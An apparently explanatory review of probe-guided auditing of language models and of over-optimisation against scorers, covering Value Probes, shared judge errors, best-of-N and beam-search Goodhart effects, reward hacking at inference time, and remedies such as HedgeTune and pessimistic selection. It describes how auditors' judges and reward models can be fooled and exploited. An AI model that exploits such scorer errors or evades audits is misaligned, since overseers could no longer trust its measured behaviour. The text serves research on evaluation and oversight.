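In Value Probes, "value" refers to the auditor's reward, whereas Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for the model's own estimate of whether it is succeeding. They used 300 synthetic conversations in which a model tries to guess a hidden rule, such as "include a dash", from the user's feedback. In a paragraph written after the model had worked out the rule, they compared the activations before and after the words that satisfied it. In Qwen3-8B, the difference gave a direction that also tracked the model's confidence on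 mathematics problems. Adding this direction to the activations made the model abandon its approach less often, and subtracting it made the model do so more often. The model therefore apparently uses this information.

A high Value Probe score means only that the auditor is likely to get the behaviour it is searching for. The target may not be aiming for that behaviour, and the score may rest on information that the target doesn't use. Adding w to the activations and watching the target's behaviour would test this, but Jao and Lampinen leave that to future work.

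### Ninety-six replies per audit

The search keeps four conversations going at once. At every turn, the auditor writes two possible next messages for each, the target replies to all eight, and the probe scores the results. The search continues only the four with the highest scores. Twelve turns produce 4 × 2 × 12 = 96 replies. The judge then scores all 96, and the highest score is the result of the audit.

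One conversation can take over the search in two turns, filling two of the four places in the first and all four in the second. This matters less than in Gambit, because an audit doesn't use a vote and needs only one conversation that shows the behaviour. But the audit can still miss other ways the behaviour appears.

Jao and Lampinen compare five methods. The first two rank the candidates with a probe, either the Expected Value Probe, trained on V_mean, or the Max Value Probe, trained on V_max. The third ranks them with Claude Opus 4.8, which reads each conversation and forecasts how strongly the target will show the behaviour in the coming turns. The fourth runs the beam search but keeps four of the eight candidates at random. The fifth is a Petri audit, which they stop once it has used as many tokens as the beam search. They count the auditor's and the target's tokens separately and use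 the later of the two stopping points, which favours Petri.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 is the auditor in every method and the judge that measures success. The targets are three sizes of Gemma 3. The 18 behaviours come from the evaluation tool *Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025). Each method ran ten times per behaviour and model, and the table shows the average peak score.

| Method | Gemma 3 4B | Gemma 3 12B | Gemma 3 27B |
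|---|---|---|---|
| Petri, same number of tokens | 0.51 | 0.57 | 0.57 |
| Beam search, random selection | 0.74 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Beam search, Expected Value Probe | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.81 |
| Beam search, Max Value Probe | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Beam search, Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.76 |

The 95 per cent interval for each average extends 0.07 to 0.11 on either side, mostly because some behaviours are much easier to bring out than others. All methods were tested on the same behaviours, so comparing the methods behaviour by behaviour gives more precise estimates of the differences between them.

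### What random selection reveals

The random version shows how much of the improvement comes from the search alone. It beat Petri by 0.24 on the 4B model and by 0.15 on each of the larger ones. With a probe, the lead over Petri was 0.30 to 0.34 on the 4B model and 0.22 to 0.24 on the others. The search structure therefore accounts for roughly two thirds or more of the improvement. The probes add another 0.06 to 0.10, and the 95 per cent interval for this gain excludes zero for both probes on all three models.

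The roughly 50 per cent increase in peak scores reported in the abstract therefore comes from the beam search and the probe together. Compared with random selection, the probe raises scores by about 10 to 15 per cent.

Jao and Lampinen attribute the gain from the search structure to "breadth plus re-scoring of siblings". Re-scoring cannot explain the random version's lead, because that version chooses its survivors without using scores. Breadth is the more likely cause. An auditor that pursues one line may spend many turns on a target that keeps refusing, while a beam search has three other conversations going. Part of the lead might also come from the auditor not having to decide when to go back, or from other differences between the two programs.

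None of the five methods runs eight separate 12-turn conversations, which would also give 96 replies. That comparison would be the counterpart of independent sampling, which did about as well as Gambit once the same kind of probe weighted its votes. Without it, the results show that breadth helps, but not whether branching from shared conversations helps.

The Value Probes reach a concordance index above 0.8 when predicting which turns the judge will flag. For a yes-or-no label, this index is the same as AUROC. As with SWIFT, the gain over random selection shows that the probes do more than recognise easy cases, because all eight candidates at each turn come from the same scenario.

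The choice between mean and maximum made little difference. The Max Value Probe was ahead by 0.04 on the 4B model, and on the larger models the difference was at most 0.01 and could be zero. Jao and Lampinen suggest that the two targets are too similar with only two candidates per conversation. If the two continuations have values of 0.6 and 0.4, the maximum exceeds the mean by only 0.1, and noise in the judge's scores could hide that difference.

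### A probe in place of 288 judge calls

The probes rank candidates about as well as Claude Opus 4.8. Four of six comparisons between a probe and Opus showed no clear difference. In the other two, Opus beat the Expected Value Probe by 0.05 on the 4B model, and the same kind of probe beat Opus by 0.05 on the 27B model. Opus did not clearly beat random selection on the 27B model, where its lead was 0.04 ± 0.07.

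Opus reads every candidate three times and the search uses the median forecast, which takes 3 × 96 = 288 calls per audit. The probe replaces these calls and adds almost no computation. The judge still scores all 96 replies at the end, so the probe reduces the total number of scoring calls from 384 to 96.

To train the probe, a judge must score every turn of the training audits. Scoring one past audit of 96 replies takes 96 calls. If a probe needed 100 such audits, it would take about 33 guided audits to save as many calls as the 9,600 used for scoring. That estimate excludes running the training audits. Training a separate probe for each of 18 behaviours multiplies the calls needed. For a single audit of a new behaviour, asking Opus would take fewer calls than training a probe.

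### Training on a weaker model's conversations

A well-behaved target also causes a shortage of training data. If it rarely misbehaves, nearly all scores are close to zero and the probe has little to learn from. Jao and Lampinen therefore take audits of a smaller or older model, the source, and fit the probe in three steps:

1. They keep the source's conversations and the judge's scores unchanged, and compute the values from these scores as before.
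2. The target reads each conversation, including the source's replies, and they record its activations.
3. They fit w to predict the values from the target's activations.

In reinforcement learning, this is called off-policy training, because the small model writes the training text and the target writes none of it. The small model's own activations would be useless here, because activations are lists of numbers whose lengths differ between models of different sizes.

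With Gemma 3 4B as the source, the transferred Max Value Probe scored 0.81 on the 12B model and 0.80 on the 27B model, while probes trained on each model's own audits scored 0.80 on both. The Expected Value Probe also lost no performance when transferred. On Gemma 4 31B, a model from the next generation, both transferred probes scored 0.79, compared with 0.68 for random selection, and each beat random selection on 15 of the 18 behaviours. Jao and Lampinen did not train a probe on the 31B model's own audits, so the evidence that transfer loses no performance is limited to Gemma 3.

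Much of the signal seems to be in the text itself, as in Piotrowski and colleagues' test with Llama and Phi. Lampinen and colleagues likewise found that their probe's outputs reversed even when another model had scripted the conversation.

Jao and Lampinen restrict their method to models whose activations are accessible, which excludes most commercial ones. But if the signal is in the text, running an open model on a commercial model's conversations could supply the activations for the probe. A further experiment could test this. Running the second model would cost extra, but probably far less than 288 calls to Opus.

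### The same kind of judge on both sides

Judge scores both train the probe and determine whether the search has succeeded. Suppose the judge wrongly gives high scores to replies that discuss a behaviour without showing it. The probe learns to predict those high scores, the search steers towards such replies, and the judge then counts them as successes. A fairly small error would be enough to produce the probe's whole gain. If the judge scored these replies 0.3 too high, and the share of audits ending on such a reply were 25 percentage points higher for the guided search than for the random search, the average peak would rise by 0.075.

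Comparing with the random version doesn't rule this out. The comparison removes any error that raises all methods' scores equally, but a probe that has learned the judge's mistakes finds more of them than random selection does. Jao and Lampinen checked whether clues from the audit's instructions leaked into the scores, which is a narrower problem.

The comparison with Opus is weak evidence that the probe's gain is real. Opus did not learn from the training scores, yet its forecasts worked as well as the probe on the two smaller models. If most of the probe's gain came from peculiarities of those scores, the probe should have beaten Opus on those models. However, Opus may miss the same things as Sonnet 4.6, the judge that measured success.

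The Gemma 4 31B results come closer to the needed control. Opus 4.8 replaced Sonnet 4.6 as the final judge, and the probes still beat random selection by 0.11. How much this change helps depends on which model scored the training audits, which Jao and Lampinen don't name. If it was Sonnet, the probes kept their advantage under a different judge, though one from the same company.

Judges from the same company tend to agree. In Anthropic's comparison of five judges, the two Claude models had the most similar scores. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that judges mark wrong answers as right when they would have made the same mistake, especially if the answer comes from the same provider's model. Bias towards a judge's own family should matter less here, because the targets are Google models and the judges come from other companies.

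Bringing in judges from other companies would remove only part of the problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers on 400 pairs with known labels. The three were right 92 per cent of the time on average, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independent judges would. For n judges with an average error correlation of ρ, Hossain and colleagues estimate the number of independent judges they are worth as

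n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ).

For three judges and ρ = 0.56, this gives 3 / 2.12, or about 1.4. On 300 pairs from a safety dataset, which is closer to an audit, the judges' accuracy fell to 71 per cent and the correlation was 0.60. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports a similar result for nine leading models from seven families.

Judges of different strength share fewer errors. Hossain and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.07 between the errors of leading models and those of small open ones. The small models were right about two thirds of the time, so they would be poor final judges, but they could help identify conversations that need a human reader.

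*How2Everything* (2026) trained models with one judge's scores as the reward, then had GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro score the results as well. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 gained 13.2 points according to the original judge but only about 9.2 according to each outside judge, around 30 per cent less. Training optimises more strongly against a judge than a search that keeps half its candidates at each turn, so the drop for Value Probes might be smaller. Re-scoring the existing conversations would measure it without new audits.

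Human labels would be better still. Gupta and colleagues labelled 40 conversations by hand and compared their ranking with those of several judges. Claude Opus 4.1 had a rank correlation of 0.86 with the humans and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 0.75 (1 is perfect agreement). For nine of ten quirks, Bloom also gave higher scores to models instructed to show the quirk than to the same models without the instructions. The judges' scores evidently reflect real differences in behaviour. But a guided search selects conversations for their predicted scores, so its selection may contain more of the judge's mistakes than an ordinary sample does. The 40 labels are therefore weak evidence of how reliable the judge is on conversations a probe has selected.

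Jao and Lampinen propose testing their method on models that researchers have trained to have a hidden objective. They could then count an audit as successful only if it uncovered that objective, whatever score the judge gave.

### The highest of many scores

Regressional Goodhart would remain a problem even if judges' errors were random. Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, showed that the option with the highest estimate is, on average, worse than its estimate, even if each estimate is unbiased. The largest of 96 independent, normally distributed errors is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above zero. If all 96 replies deserved a score of 0.3 and the judge's errors had a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score would average about 0.55. Replies from related conversations probably share some errors, which would make the effect smaller.

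Random selection is a good control here because it also produces 96 replies. Its peak benefits from luck about as much as the probe's does, so the difference of 0.06 to 0.10 cannot come from the number of attempts. The comparison with Petri is less secure because it matches the number of tokens but not necessarily the number of replies. Repeating each audit ten times makes the averages steadier but doesn't remove the upward bias, because each result is still a maximum.

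It is uncertain how much randomness the judge adds to the scores. Gupta and colleagues had judges score the same conversations five times and found that Claude models almost never changed their scores. Anthropic's earlier experiments found more variation, with correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between two scorings by the same judge. Jao and Lampinen score each reply once. Repeated scoring would reduce random errors but would not reveal mistakes that a judge makes every time.

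The target's replies vary too. Gupta and colleagues ran the same scenarios five times and found that those with middling average scores varied most, since small differences could push their scores either way. A peak of 0.9 may come from a reply that the target would give once in fifty attempts. That is still a real finding if the question is whether the behaviour can occur at all, but it doesn't show how often it occurs. To find out, an auditor could take the highest-scoring conversation, have the target answer its last message many more times, and have a different judge score the new replies. The average of those scores would not have the upward bias of a maximum.

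## When more search raises the score but not the result: reward-model search and a robot policy

Random errors of ordinary size inflate the highest of many scores, but they can't explain why Cobbe and colleagues' verifier became less accurate when it ranked more than about 400 solutions. More selection makes the result worse only if some errors are very large or the errors depend on the kind of output.

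### Score as quality plus error

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, split a score U into two parts:

U = V + X

V is the output's quality and X is the scorer's error. In the simplest case, V and X are independent and each normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. This is the earlier example of regressional Goodhart, where on average half of the winning score is quality.

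| Outputs sampled | Average score of the winner | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

Each tenfold increase in sampling adds less quality than the one before (1.09, then 0.68, 0.52 and 0.43), but the gain stays positive. A noisier scorer makes all the gains smaller. If the error has a standard deviation of 3, the highest-scoring of 100 outputs has an average quality of 0.79 instead of 1.77.

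The result changes if the error has a heavy tail, meaning the chance of an error above x shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of x. Suppose this chance is 1/x² for every x above 1, while quality still follows the normal distribution. An output can reach a score of 10 with a quality of 5 and an error of 5, or with an average quality of 0 and an error of 10. A quality of 5 is about 270,000 times rarer than a quality of 0, but an error of 10 is only 8 times rarer than an error of 5. Almost all outputs that score 10 therefore have about average quality and large errors.

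In this example, an output with a high score u has an expected quality of roughly 3/u, which is 0.3 at a score of 10 and 0.03 at a score of 100. About one output in 100 has an error above 10, and about one in 10,000 has an error above 100. Going from best-of-100 to best-of-10,000 therefore raises the winning score about tenfold and cuts the gain in quality to about a tenth.

Kwa and colleagues prove a general version of this for a search that keeps every output scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of quality and has a sufficiently heavier tail than quality does, raising the threshold eventually returns average quality to its level without selection. If the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, average quality keeps growing.

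The logistic function keeps a probe's scores between 0 and 1 but doesn't change their order, and best-of-N depends only on the order. If some traces have the highest w · h + b because of large errors, they remain at the top. Bounding the score can help when its size matters, as in a weighted vote.

Kwa and colleagues tested whether real scorers have heavy tails by having the reward model Starling 7B-alpha score 16,000 texts written by Llama 7B-chat. The scores were approximately normally distributed, which suggests light-tailed errors. The researchers also searched automatically for token sequences with unusually high rewards, but the sequences they found scored only slightly higher than ordinary text and were extremely improbable. Much larger errors could still exist, because the researchers searched only a tiny part of the possible texts.

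Light tails are not enough to prevent over-optimisation if the error depends on quality. In one of Kwa and colleagues' examples, the scorer makes normally distributed errors on middling outputs, those with quality V between −1 and 1, and no errors on others. The errors average zero at every level of quality, but very high scores still come almost entirely from middling outputs, because only their scores can be raised by error. (Average quality should approach 1 as selection gets stronger, not 0 as the paper says, because the better middling outputs need a smaller error to reach a high score.) Kwa and colleagues suspect that such dependence explains why over-optimisation still happens in practice with reward models whose scores are light-tailed.

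### How much pressure selection applies

Selection changes how likely each output is. Researchers measure the size of this change with the KL divergence,

D = Σ P(x) ln(P(x) / Q(x)),

where Q(x) is the probability that the model writes output x and P(x) is the probability that the search returns it. The unit is the nat. If a search returns a random output from the top tenth, each of those outputs becomes ten times as likely as before, and D is ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

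For best-of-N, let u be the share of the model's outputs that score below the winner. The winner beats all N − 1 others with probability u^(N−1), and any of the N outputs could be the winner, so u has the density N u^(N−1). Without selection the density would be 1. The KL divergence is the average of ln(N u^(N−1)), which works out as

D = ln N − (N − 1)/N.

This gives 0.81 nats for N = 5, 3.6 for N = 100 and 5.9 for N = 1,000. The pressure is lower if outputs repeat or tie, so the formula is an upper limit. For a model with only two equally likely answers, the pressure can never exceed ln 2, or 0.69 nats, however many times the model is sampled. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) derives tighter limits that account for the probability of each output.

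Searches that select at every step apply much more pressure than best-of-N for the same amount of writing. Suppose a solution has 20 steps, and at each one the model writes 5 continuations and keeps the one with the highest score. It writes 100 steps in total, the same as for 5 complete solutions. Best-of-5 selects once and applies up to 0.81 nats of pressure. The stepwise search selects 20 times and applies up to 20 × 0.81 = 16.2 nats, because the divergence of a whole text is the sum of the divergences at each step. Best-of-N would need about 29 million complete solutions to apply that much pressure.

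ReProbe's beam search keeps the best 5 of 25 candidates at each step, so a partial trace becomes at most five times as likely as before. Over six steps, this allows up to 9.7 nats of pressure, compared with 1.4 for best-of-ten. Qwen3-8B was less accurate on MATH with this search than with a single answer, whichever scorer was used. The higher pressure is a plausible reason.

The damage a search does depends on more than optimization pressure. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, a model can reach any average score with almost no divergence from its starting point and no gain in quality. It does this by slightly increasing how often it writes texts that the reward hugely overrates. *CriticHack* (2026) gives an example from robots trained on learned visual rewards. One reward raised both the success rate and the number of failures involving the wrong object,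 yet the policies trained on it had moved about as far from their starting point, measured in KL divergence, as policies trained on rewards without this side effect.

### Measured curves

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton of OpenAI measured the effect of optimizing answers more strongly against a reward model. Collecting enough human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the ground truth and called its score the gold score. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on these labels. They then selected answers that scored highly on the smaller models, or trained a model to produce such answers, and recorded how the gold score changed.

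With d = √D, the gains in gold score followed two curves:

Best-of-N: R = d(α − βd)

Reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the scorer and differ between the two methods. For small d, the gain under best-of-N is close to αd. The term with β grows faster and eventually turns the curve downwards, with a peak at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, or 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 samples. At 25 nats, the gain would have fallen back to zero.

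Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-N formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples. It then predicted the results well for up to 60,000 samples, or about 10 nats. In the reinforcement-learning formula, ln d grows more slowly than d, so the gold score falls more gradually after its peak. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on preferences, without a separate reward model.

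Larger scorers had smaller values of β, so they held up better under heavier optimization. More training data also helped, but scorers trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance, whatever their size. Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for the effect of data, as *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also notes. The size of the model writing the answers made little difference to where the gold score peaked, with the 1.2- and 6-billion-parameter models peaking at almost the same divergence.

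We can't apply these results to probes by comparing parameter counts. SWIFT has fewer parameters than any of Gao and colleagues' scorers, but it reads activations from an 8-billion-parameter model, so its robustness could depend more on that model than on its own size.

Reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-N to reach the same gold score, so Gao and colleagues warn against using KL divergence to compare different methods. The stepwise search's 16.2 nats give reason to expect over-optimisation sooner, but we can't use the best-of-N curve to predict where the stepwise search will peak. Finding that peak requires running the search at several budgets.

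### Beam search on easy and hard problems

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally*, did this with PaLM 2-S*, a Google model now several generations old, on 500 MATH problems with budgets of 4, 16, 64 and 256 solutions. Their scorer was a process reward model that estimated how likely each partial solution was to end in a correct answer, which makes it a value function. They had first tried training a scorer on PRM800K, whose solutions came from GPT-4, but even best-of-N easily exploited it. They think this was because PaLM's solutions differed from GPT-4's. Probes trained on the model's own traces avoid this mismatch.

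In the beam search, the model wrote N candidate steps at a time, the search kept the best quarter, and the model continued each of those in four ways. A search with N candidates therefore generated about as much text as sampling N independent solutions. Both methods ended with a vote weighted by the scores.

With small budgets, beam search was much more accurate than independent sampling. Its lead shrank as the budget grew, and at the largest budgets it often fell behind. Snell and colleagues sorted the problems into five difficulty levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 attempts. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as its budget grew from 4 to 256, while independent sampling did not. On levels 3 and 4, beam search was consistently better. On level 5, neither method made much progress.

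On easy problems, selecting answers by score can help only a little and can do much more harm. If the model is right 90 per cent of the time, perfect selection can add only 10 points. Most candidates are already correct, so differences between their scores come largely from features unrelated to correctness, and repeated selection magnifies those features. On harder problems, most candidates contain mistakes, and the benefit of removing those candidates can outweigh the harm from selecting for unrelated features. ReProbe's results on MATH fit this explanation, because Qwen3-8B already solved most of those problems with a single answer.

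The solutions also showed signs of over-optimisation. Some ended in repetitive steps that added no information, while others were only one or two steps long. The scorer seems to have rewarded both patterns. These patterns are easy to detect, but a search could also exploit less visible errors.

Snell and colleagues also tried looking ahead: before scoring a step, the model continued the solution by up to three more steps, and the search used the score at the end. This should make the estimates more accurate, but it generally did worse than the other methods at the same budget. They suggest over-optimisation as the reason, since a stronger search exploits the scorer more. But looking three steps ahead also takes about four times as much computation per candidate, so the search could consider fewer candidates. The experiment doesn't separate the two explanations.

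Choosing the best search method for each difficulty level nearly matched the accuracy of best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the computation, for example with 16 solutions instead of 64. This comparison doesn't count the 2,048 attempts used to measure difficulty. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) also reports that the best method depends strongly on the model, the scorer and the problem's difficulty.

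### Discarding every workable solution

Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared beam search with independent sampling on two other models, Mistral 7B and DeepSeekMath 7B. They used a process reward model and an outcome value model, which learns from final answers to estimate how likely a partial solution is to succeed. They measured coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct finished solution.

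Beam search generated eight candidates at every step of each finished solution, so it produced about eight times as much text as independent sampling. It still fell behind as the number of solutions grew. On GSM8K, search with the process reward model was more than 20 points ahead with one solution. It had lost that lead by 16 solutions and was about 5 points behind with 32. On MATH, independent sampling overtook search with the outcome value model at only 4 solutions.

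The table shows beam search's lead in coverage over independent sampling for DeepSeekMath 7B on MATH, in percentage points. Yu and colleagues used the benchmark's own difficulty levels. For the last row, they trained the models without any level 5 problems.

| Difficulty | Outcome value model, 1 solution | Outcome value model, 32 solutions | Process reward model, 1 solution | Process reward model, 32 solutions |
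|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | +11.6 | −3.1 | +8.5 | −11.6 |
| Level 2 | +23.0 | −6.0 | +18.9 | −24.4 |
| Level 3 | +21.3 | −15.6 | +12.1 | −42.5 |
| Level 4 | +17.7 | −19.3 | +13.5 | −43.8 |
| Level 5 | +7.0 | −23.9 | +2.5 | −37.8 |
| Level 5, not in training | +1.2 | −32.8 | +5.0 | −39.1 |

The losses are generally larger on hard problems, whereas Snell and colleagues found that beam search did most harm on easy ones. The different measures probably explain this. On a hard problem, 32 independent attempts may include one correct solution, which is enough for coverage. A system that returns a single answer must also select that solution, and may fail to. Because coverage includes the full benefit of diverse attempts, independent sampling looks better on this measure than it would in normal use.

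Beam search can also lose coverage just because its solutions share prefixes. To find out how much the scorer contributed, Yu and colleagues examined the problems that search with the outcome value model had failed to solve. They had the language model continue each partial solution 4 times on GSM8K or 16 times on MATH, and counted it as workable if any continuation reached the right answer. In 77 to 89 per cent of the failures, the search had workable partial solutions at some step and discarded all of them. This may overstate the scorer's contribution, because a flawed partial solution can reach the right answer by luck.

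When Yu and colleagues raised the number of candidates at the first step to 256, more problems had at least one workable candidate, but the chance that the scorer kept one rose only slightly, levelled off or even fell.

All the scorers in these search experiments take text as input, not activations. The same mathematics applies to a probe, since its score on a frozen model is also a fixed function of the text, but its errors may differ in size and cause. SWIFT's largest test, with 64 answers, applied at most 3.2 nats of selection pressure, while the accuracy of Cobbe and colleagues' verifier began to fall at about 5. A long beam search can apply much more.

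### Reranking a robot's actions

*When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a study on the website of the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, tested an internal score on a robot policy, the model that chooses a robot's actions. The policy, Octo-Base, ran in the SimplerEnv simulator and output short sequences of actions called chunks. The score came from a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents an activation as a combination of a few features from a much larger learned set.

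The features looked promising because some varied with the task and its phase, some responded to the choice of action, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The study then used them without further training. At each decision, a program generated several candidate chunks and chose the one whose features gave the highest internal reward. The chosen chunks had much higher internal reward than chunks picked at random.

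Task success did not improve. The study ran four episodes, each with a fixed random seed.

| How the robot chose its actions | Successful episodes |
|---|---|
| Octo-Base as normal | 4 of 4 |
| Manual sampler, without reranking | 3 of 4 |
| Highest internal reward | 1 of 4 |
| Random chunk | 1 of 4 |
| Highest reward from random features | 1 of 4 |

Selecting chunks by the internal reward succeeded only as often as choosing them at random, so the reward seems to have carried no useful information about which chunk to choose. Random choice also reduced successes from three or four to one, so the drop can't be attributed to the reward. This differs from Snell and colleagues' easy problems, where stronger optimisation made a useful scorer harmful.

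A likely reason is that a feature can predict which episodes succeed without showing which action is best at a given moment. For example, a feature that responds when the gripper is close to the object would be more active in successful episodes, but the candidate chunks being compared all start with the gripper in the same place. Campos and colleagues' predictors of program correctness had a similar weakness.

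Four episodes are too few for firm conclusions. If the normal policy and the reranker were equally good, five successes would still split at least as unevenly as 4 to 1 about 14 per cent of the time. The normal policy also succeeded in all four episodes, so no method could have beaten it. A larger test would need episodes that the policy sometimes fails, and enough of them to detect a moderate difference between the internal reward and random choice.

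### Sampling fewer answers

The simplest remedy is to stop increasing N before quality falls. Suppose a scorer ranks the lower 99 per cent of answers perfectly but puts worthless answers in the top 1 per cent. Let an answer's quality equal its percentile, on a scale from 0 to 1, except in that top 1 per cent, where it is 0. Average quality under best-of-N is then N/(N + 1) × 0.99^(N+1). It rises from 0.49 with one answer to 0.76 with 4 and 0.81 with 10, then falls to 0.51 with 64. A scorer that is wrong about one answer in a hundred can therefore lose nearly all its benefit at N = 64, a sample size that many of the probe studies used.

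*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) introduces HedgeTune, a method that chooses N automatically. HedgeTune needs a set of answers labeled once with both the scorer's rating and the true quality. It converts the ratings to percentiles, gives each percentile u the weight N u^(N−1) that it has under best-of-N, and finds the N at which average true quality stops rising.

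Khalaf and colleagues justify this with a theorem that, as N grows, average quality either moves in one direction or changes direction once. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, but it doesn't hold for all of them. Suppose the only correct answers are those between the 90th and 99th percentiles of the score and those in the top 0.01 per cent. Best-of-N is then right about 71 per cent of the time at N = 25, 6 per cent at N = 500 and 99 per cent at N = 50,000, so its accuracy rises, falls and rises again. The theorem's conclusion does hold if quality rises with the score up to some point and falls after it, which is probably more common.

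The HedgeTune experiments used answers from a 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with a larger reward model as the measure of true quality and small scorers trained on its preferences. HedgeTune found the number of samples at which quality peaked in cases where further sampling reduced it. When a scorer's higher ratings always meant lower true quality, the best choice was not to select among answers at all.

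Calibration should be easy for a correctness probe, because its developers have labelled answers and can set some aside. But the best N for familiar questions may be too high for new ones. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, search lost more ground on types of problems left out of training. Calibration would be harder for an audit like Jao and Lampinen's, which has no reference answers.

### Selecting less strictly

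Soft best-of-N reduces the pressure without reducing the number of samples. It picks an answer at random, with probabilities proportional to e^(λr), where r is the score. At λ = 0 every answer is equally likely, and as λ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-N. With λ = 5, the five traces in the pens example, which scored 0.41, 0.83, 0.37, 0.74 and 0.52, have probabilities of 6, 48, 5, 31 and 10 per cent. The method returns the correct answer, 20 euros, 79 per cent of the time, whereas ordinary best-of-N always returns it. Softer selection is less accurate than ordinary best-of-N when the highest-scoring answer is right, but it can avoid the error when that answer is wrong.

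In a synthetic test, Khalaf and colleagues reversed the relation between score and quality for the top 5 per cent of 60,000 responses to one prompt. With about 50 or more samples, soft best-of-N with a tuned λ gave about 10 per cent more true reward than ordinary best-of-N. Because the researchers built the error into the scorer, the test shows that the method can work but not how large the gain would be with a real scorer.

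*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) bounds the scorer error that a search can expect. Let ε² be the scorer's average squared error on answers the model normally writes. Best-of-N makes any answer at most N times as likely, so the average squared error on its winners is at most Nε², and the typical error is at most √N × ε. With scores between 0 and 1 and ε = 0.05, this limit is 0.2 for 16 answers and 0.5 for 100. For 400 answers it reaches 1, which is the largest error possible, so the bound no longer guarantees anything. Huang and colleagues also prove that in the worst case, the loss grows at about this rate.

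Their alternative limits how much more likely any answer can become. It gives an answer with score r the weight

w = max(0, (r − λ) / β),

where β sets how cautious the selection is and λ is a threshold. The algorithm chooses λ so that the weights average 1. For the pens example with β = 0.1, the threshold is 0.535. The three careless traces get a weight of zero, while the two correct ones get 2.95 and 2.05. The algorithm then draws a second set of answers and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight, returning the first it accepts. In this example, trace 2 would be 59 per cent of the selection and trace 4 the other 41 per cent.

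No answer can have a weight above (1 − λ)/β, here 4.65, because scores don't exceed 1. In best-of-N, the limit is N, so it rises as the model writes more answers. Huang and colleagues call their method pessimistic because it discounts very high scores on rare answers. They prove that its guaranteed performance doesn't get worse as N grows, and that with the right β this guarantee is within a constant factor of the best any method can achieve.

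On GSM8K, with the OASST reward model, best-of-N's accuracy rose and then fell as it drew more samples, while the pessimistic method's accuracy didn't show this fall. However, the right β depends on the scorer's error and on how often the model writes good answers, and developers usually don't know either. The second set of answers can also double the compute needed for sampling. With a well-chosen N, ordinary best-of-N may do just as well.

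These methods choose once among finished answers. In a search that selects at every step, a limit on each choice can still allow a lot of selection pressure in total. If each of 20 steps can make a continuation up to twice as likely, a complete solution can become about a million times as likely.

Yu and colleagues tested a beam search that kept 8 of 64 partial solutions at each step, choosing them at random with probabilities that favoured higher scores. Compared with always keeping the top 8, this raised the chance of retaining a workable solution by 1.6 to 2.0 points on GSM8K and by up to 6.1 points on MATH. The gain reached 11.8 points on level 4 problems that the scorer hadn't been trained on.

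On MATH, the softest of their three settings worked best. The outcome value model estimates a probability, so its scores should be roughly between 0 and 1. In the softest setting, the highest-scoring candidate would then be only about 1.1 times as likely to be drawn first as the lowest-scoring one. Nearly random selection therefore kept workable solutions more often than strictly following the scorer's ranking did. Yu and colleagues measured this at individual selection steps of searches that had used the strict rule, so a complete search with softer selection might behave differently.

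## One probe used first to select and then to train: the Countdown study

Training on a probe's score can change the activations the probe reads, while search cannot. In *Reading vs. Writing a Near-Oracle Internal Verifier*, Yeung and Ramaswamy (2026) used one correctness probe first for selection and then for training, on arithmetic problems whose answers a short program can check exactly. Their study is a student project for a Stanford course on reinforcement learning, not a peer-reviewed paper. Stanford's *cs224r final projects* lists it with an honourable mention. The training results come from one model with 0.5 billion parameters, apparently from a single run of each design.

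### The task and the probe

In a Countdown problem, the solver gets three or four whole numbers and a target, and must write an equation that reaches the target using each number exactly once. For the numbers 97, 11 and 46 and the target 62, a correct answer is 97 − 46 + 11. The checking program scores a correct answer 1, a wrong answer in a readable form 0.1, and an output with no readable answer 0.

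Yeung and Ramaswamy started from a version of Qwen2.5-0.5B that had already learned from worked Countdown examples and got about 29 per cent of problems right. They trained it for 100 steps with RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), a reinforcement-learning method that samples several answers to each problem and compares each answer's reward r_i with the average reward of the others:

A_i = r_i − (average of r_j over the other answers)

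An update makes answers with a positive A_i more likely and answers with a negative A_i less likely. If four answers receive rewards of 1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.1, A_i is 0.9 for the first and −0.3 for each of the others. With the checker's score as the reward, accuracy rose to about 55 per cent.

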